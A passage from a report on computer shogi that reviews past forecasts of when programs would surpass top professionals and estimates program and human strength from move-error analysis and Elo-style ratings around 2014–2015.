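Professionals kept playing ranging rook, although programs rate it as slightly worse and the leading ones had largely stopped playing it. It appeared in about 1,100 professional games in each of the 2016 and 2021 seasons. Kosaku suggests this is because such games tend to last longer, which gives a human opponent more chances to make a mistake. A small disadvantage in the opening then matters less than it would against a program.

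Programs also changed how people watched the game. From 2013, Dwango's broadcasts displayed a program's score for the position, which helped beginners see who was ahead. Commentators were uncomfortable when the score differed from their own judgement, until the Meijin's defeat made such disagreements seem normal. Some viewers complained that the scores spoiled the suspense and that they wanted to hear the commentator's opinion. But the practice continued, and Shiba and Noda report that professional organisations and the Asahi and Mainichi newspapers use a shogi program in their broadcasts.

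## When computers were expected to pass the top professionals

Forecasts of when computers would overtake shogi professionals go back to at least 1996. Some were about a program beating any active professional, which Ponanza did on 30 March 2013, although Akara had already beaten a women's professional in October 2010. Others were about a program beating a reigning Meijin, which Ponanza did on 1 April 2017.

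Many researchers had a harder test in mind, which was winning most games against the very best players. No match has shown when programs first passed it. Habu never played one of the leading programs in the Denou-sen, and Watanabe's only major public game against a program was his win over Bonanza in 2007. The estimates described below point to about 2015, so this report uses that year to score forecasts of this kind.

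The dates of Ponanza's two wins also depend on the Japan Shogi Association's restrictions on games between professionals and computers. Programs may have been good enough to win some time before they had the chance.

Kubo raises the more general problem that people change their standards as they get used to machines. Americans in the early twentieth century called vending machines robots, which nobody would do now. Winning games is a steadier standard than most, but people can still disagree about which opponents count and under what conditions.

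### Forecasts by players and programmers

Forecasts about computer chess had already been wrong in both directions. In slides from May 2015, Matsubara recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, boasted in the 1950s that a program would beat the world champion within ten years. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said that this would never happen. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, about three decades later than Simon expected.

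Habu made a much better forecast in 1996. When asked when a computer would beat him, he answered "2015", according to *Computer Shogi through 2000* (Takizawa and Grimbergen, 2000). The best programs had only just reached the lowest amateur dan grade. Habu was the strongest player of the time, so his forecast is best read as a prediction about the top of the profession, and in that sense it was almost exactly right. It was also within two years of both the first defeat of an active professional and the defeat of the Meijin.

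Forecasts in the 1990s varied so much that one was likely to be close. The Seattle Times' *Computers Are Still No Match For Japan's Shogi Masters* (1999) reported predictions of when a computer might beat Habu that ranged from ten years to never. Ten years would have meant 2009, about six years too early. Habu joked in the same article that in a two-day game he would want the computer's power shut off while he rested. The 2016 match had a similar rule, which required Ponanza to stop calculating overnight.

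Some forecasts can't be scored because they give no date. *Computer Shogi Will Come of Age* (1998) appeared in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, the society behind Akara. Its Japanese title is a question about whether a computer can beat the Meijin, and neither that title nor the English one includes a year. Around 2004, Takizawa wrote in *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004* that a good program would beat a professional "in the near future". A program first beat an active professional in public about nine years later, which is longer than that phrase suggests.

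Takizawa had some reason for confidence, because programs had been improving steadily. In a 2010 chronology, he notes that one of his own programs was rated 5-kyu, five grades below amateur 1-dan, in 1984. By 2003 the best programs were 5-dan, so they had improved by about one grade every two years for almost two decades. Extending this trend would have given a good forecast of when programs would reach the level of strong amateurs. But it was hard to know how much further they had to go to reach Habu's level, since amateur grades don't measure that distance.

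Watanabe reportedly told the *Yomiuri Shimbun* in June 2008 that he could keep beating shogi programs for another ten years, but this quotation is unconfirmed. If it is accurate, he was probably about three years too optimistic, though he never played a match to test the prediction. In a 2012 interview with the *Asahi Shimbun*, he put programs at the level of a 4-dan professional, the lowest professional rank.

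### The computing society's challenge

The Information Processing Society's plan to beat a top professional began in the winter of 2007, when Matsubara, a board member, was out drinking with the society's vice-president, Hideyuki Nakashima, and its secretary-general. They thought that if the leading programmers worked together and the society supplied fast computers, they might beat a top professional in 2010, in time for the society's fiftieth anniversary. Matsubara admits that alcohol contributed to the idea, but they still liked it when they were sober.

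The board approved the project in early 2008. The original schedule called for matches against a women's professional in early 2009, a male professional that autumn, and a top professional, ideally Habu, in 2010. A likely sponsor withdrew, and the financial crisis made it impossible to find another. Because of this delay, the plan's failure doesn't by itself show that the forecast behind it was wrong. But Akara's hard-fought win over Shimizu in 2010 suggests that a computer would have been unlikely to beat Habu that year.

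On 2 April 2010, three of the society's leaders went to the Association in academic gowns and delivered a written challenge to its president, Yonenaga. If the computer beat Shimizu, it would play a male professional next, and if it lost, it would go back to playing amateurs. Matsubara expected the computer to play a top professional within a few years and win. The Association was in less of a hurry and was thinking of having the Meijin play in about five years, according to Nakashima, who worried that programs would be too strong by then for a good contest.

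Takizawa already thought it would be difficult for Shimizu to win. In 2005 he had worried that the program Gekisashi would be crushed when it entered a national amateur tournament, but five years later he worried that this would happen to the human player. Matsubara told reporters that Akara had a 95 per cent chance of winning, reasoning that a researcher cannot say 100, but privately he put it at about 75 per cent.

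Around the beginning of 2011, after Akara won, Matsubara made a more definite forecast that computers would be able to challenge and beat a top professional by 2015 at the latest.

| Made | Forecaster | Event | Expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Habu | A program beats Habu | 2015 | About zero |
| 1999 | The earliest forecast in The Seattle Times | A program beats Habu | 2009 | 6 years too early |
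| About 2004 | Takizawa | A program beats a professional | "Near future" | Took about 9 years |
| 2007–08 | Matsubara and Nakashima | A program beats a top professional | 2010 | 5 years too early |
| 2008 | Watanabe (unconfirmed) | Programs overtake Watanabe | 2018 or later | At least 3 years too late |
| 2010 | The Association, according to Nakashima | The Meijin plays a program | About 2015 | 2 years too early |
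| About 2011 | Matsubara | A program can beat a top professional | 2015 at the latest | About zero |

The two best scores depend on programs having overtaken the best players in 2015. Matsubara also wrote the society's 2015 declaration that programs had caught up. He was in effect judging his own forecast, so it matters whether anyone else's evidence supports that date.

### Measuring strength without a match

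Ratings are the usual way to compare players who haven't met. In the Elo system, players gain points when they win and lose points when they lose, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected result. A player 100 points ahead should score about 64 per cent, and one 200 points ahead about 76 per cent. In *Pro Shogi Player's Rating and Game Records Analysis*, Yamashita (2014) calculated ratings from about 56,000 games. At the end of June 2014, Habu led with 1,983 points, followed by Masayuki Toyoshima with 1,871. Amahiko Sato, the future Meijin, was ninth with 1,792.

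These ratings could not show how programs compared with professionals, because the two had played so few games against each other. Yamashita, who wrote the program YSS, therefore also estimated strength from the moves played. Bonanza examined each position to a fixed depth of 11 moves and scored it before and after the player's move. If the player chose a different move from Bonanza's and the score fell, the drop counted as a mistake. Yamashita added up the drops and divided by the number of moves examined, including the good ones.

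The calculation left out the first 40 moves, which players often know from memory, and positions where one side was already far ahead. To turn the average mistake into a rating, Yamashita used games by amateurs of known strength on the online server Shogi Club 24 and fitted a straight line:

rating = 4620 − 3148 × average mistake

On Bonanza's scale, capturing a pawn changes the score by 1.74. A player whose average mistake is 0.83, about half of that, is rated roughly 2,000. Habu's rating from 536 title-match games was 3,246, which corresponds to an average mistake of about 0.44, a quarter of a pawn capture. When Yamashita repeated the analysis with a stronger program, GPSFish, Habu's rating was 3,347.

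Bonanza could probably judge players stronger than itself. Its own strength at this depth was only about 2,700, but Yamashita found that much shallower searches could still rank players some 600 or 700 points above their own level. On that basis, the deeper search should work up to about 3,400, which is enough for Habu. Yamashita also compared the estimates for one former Meijin, Hifumi Kato, with a rating based only on wins and losses, and the two agreed closely from 1970 onwards.

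The method needed about 20 games per player because it discarded so many positions. Baba and Ito later found, in *Shogi Player's Rating Estimation Method using Fewer Game Records*, that close positions are the most informative. They got fairly accurate estimates from three or four games by having people play a program designed to keep the game close.

Yamashita's figures are much less reliable for programs. NineDayFever, one of the strongest programs of 2014, was rated 3,793, more than 500 points above Habu's rating from the same analysis. Yamashita thought this was probably too high. If Bonanza analysed its own games in this way, it would find no mistakes, and the formula would give it a rating of 4,620 however well it played. Programs that judge positions in similar ways to Bonanza may also have somewhat inflated ratings. For example, a version of GPSFish running on a faster machine scored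 3,820 when GPSFish analysed its games but 3,320 when Bonanza did, although this was based on only 11 games.

Actual game results give a more believable figure. NineDayFever had a rating of 3,316 on floodgate, a server where programs play one another. In 2007 the server's organisers had matched its scale to Shogi Club 24's, using YSS's rating on that site, so a rough comparison with Habu is possible. NineDayFever's expected score against Habu was about 60 per cent using the Bonanza-based estimate of his strength, and about 46 per cent using the GPSFish-based one. These figures suggest that the best programs and the best human were about equal in mid-2014.

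The highest rating on floodgate then rose from 3,252 in May 2014 to 3,626 a year later, when Ponanza held it. By the same comparison, Ponanza would have scored between 83 and 90 per cent against Habu. This estimate is rough, because floodgate games allowed 15 minutes a side and Habu's title matches lasted one or two days. Ratings earned only against other programs may also exaggerate how well a program would do against people. But the comparison would have to be wrong by about 300 points for Habu to have been level with Ponanza in May 2015.

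In faster games, Ponanza may have been ahead earlier. It reached a rating of 3,453 on Shogi Club 24 in 2013, when the human record there was 3,312.

### The 2015 declaration and the professionals' win

The society announced the end of its project in the November 2015 issue of its magazine. In the declaration, Matsubara says that programs had caught up with the top professionals by February 2015. This meant that a program would probably win more often than it lost over a large number of games, though not necessarily every time.

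As evidence for this, Matsubara cites a two-page article by Yoshiyuki Kotani, whose title is a question about whether programs had reached the top human level. The article came out in August 2014, six months before the declaration's date of February 2015, so that date was presumably a projection. Yamashita's data and the floodgate ratings suggest that it was a reasonable one.

Matsubara acknowledged that no top professional had played a program since the project began. The declaration defines a top professional as someone who has held several titles, such as the Meijin and Ryuo, for some years. Even Amahiko Sato would not have met this definition in April 2017, because he had been Meijin for less than a year.

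Awkwardly for the society, the professionals had won the 2015 team match 3–2 that spring, after the date when programs had supposedly caught up. They had won without their very best players. Of the fifteen professionals in the three team matches, only Toyoshima was in Yamashita's top ten in 2014, and he had beaten YSS that year.

Matsubara had answered this objection in May 2015, arguing that the limits on hardware and the ban on late changes made the match in effect a handicap contest in the professionals' favour. Selene lost because of a rule violation. Akutsu steered AWAKE into a position that triggered a fault an amateur had already exposed in a public game. AWAKE's programmer knew about the fault, but the rules did not allow a repair. The programmer resigned the game as soon as the fault appeared, partly in protest, with a lot of play still left.

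Without those two games, the programs won 2–1. Ignoring them completely would be too generous to the programs, though, since both sides had accepted the rules. The small number of games is a better reason not to read much into the score. A program with a 60 per cent chance of winning each game would lose at least three out of five about 32 per cent of the time. With a 75 per cent chance, which may be fairer given that the opponents were weaker than Habu, it would do so about 10 per cent of the time.

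So the declaration and the result are compatible, but the declaration should have been explicitly limited to ordinary play, excluding games against a professional who had studied a fixed program. The advantage of such study seems to have shrunk quickly, since neither Yamasaki nor Sato won a game against Ponanza even with it.

Other observers date the change differently. Kosaku, looking back, thinks several programs were approaching the top human level as early as April 2011. Takizawa was more cautious. In June 2014 he described programs as close to the level of the top professionals. By October 2015, in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)* (2015), he considered them equal, and in 2019 he rated them stronger. His 2015 assessment is slightly weaker than the society's claim, but it supports roughly the same date.

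In the May 2015 slides, Matsubara went further than the later declaration and said that a program could already outscore Habu if its developers seriously tried, and that within five or six years no human would be able to win. He worried that shogi would repeat Othello's mistake, where the top human did not play a computer until 1997 and lost badly. He also worried that the best shogi players might avoid a match, so that programs would overtake them without anyone seeing it happen. When Sato played Ponanza two years later, he was already losing almost every practice game, if the account of those games is right.
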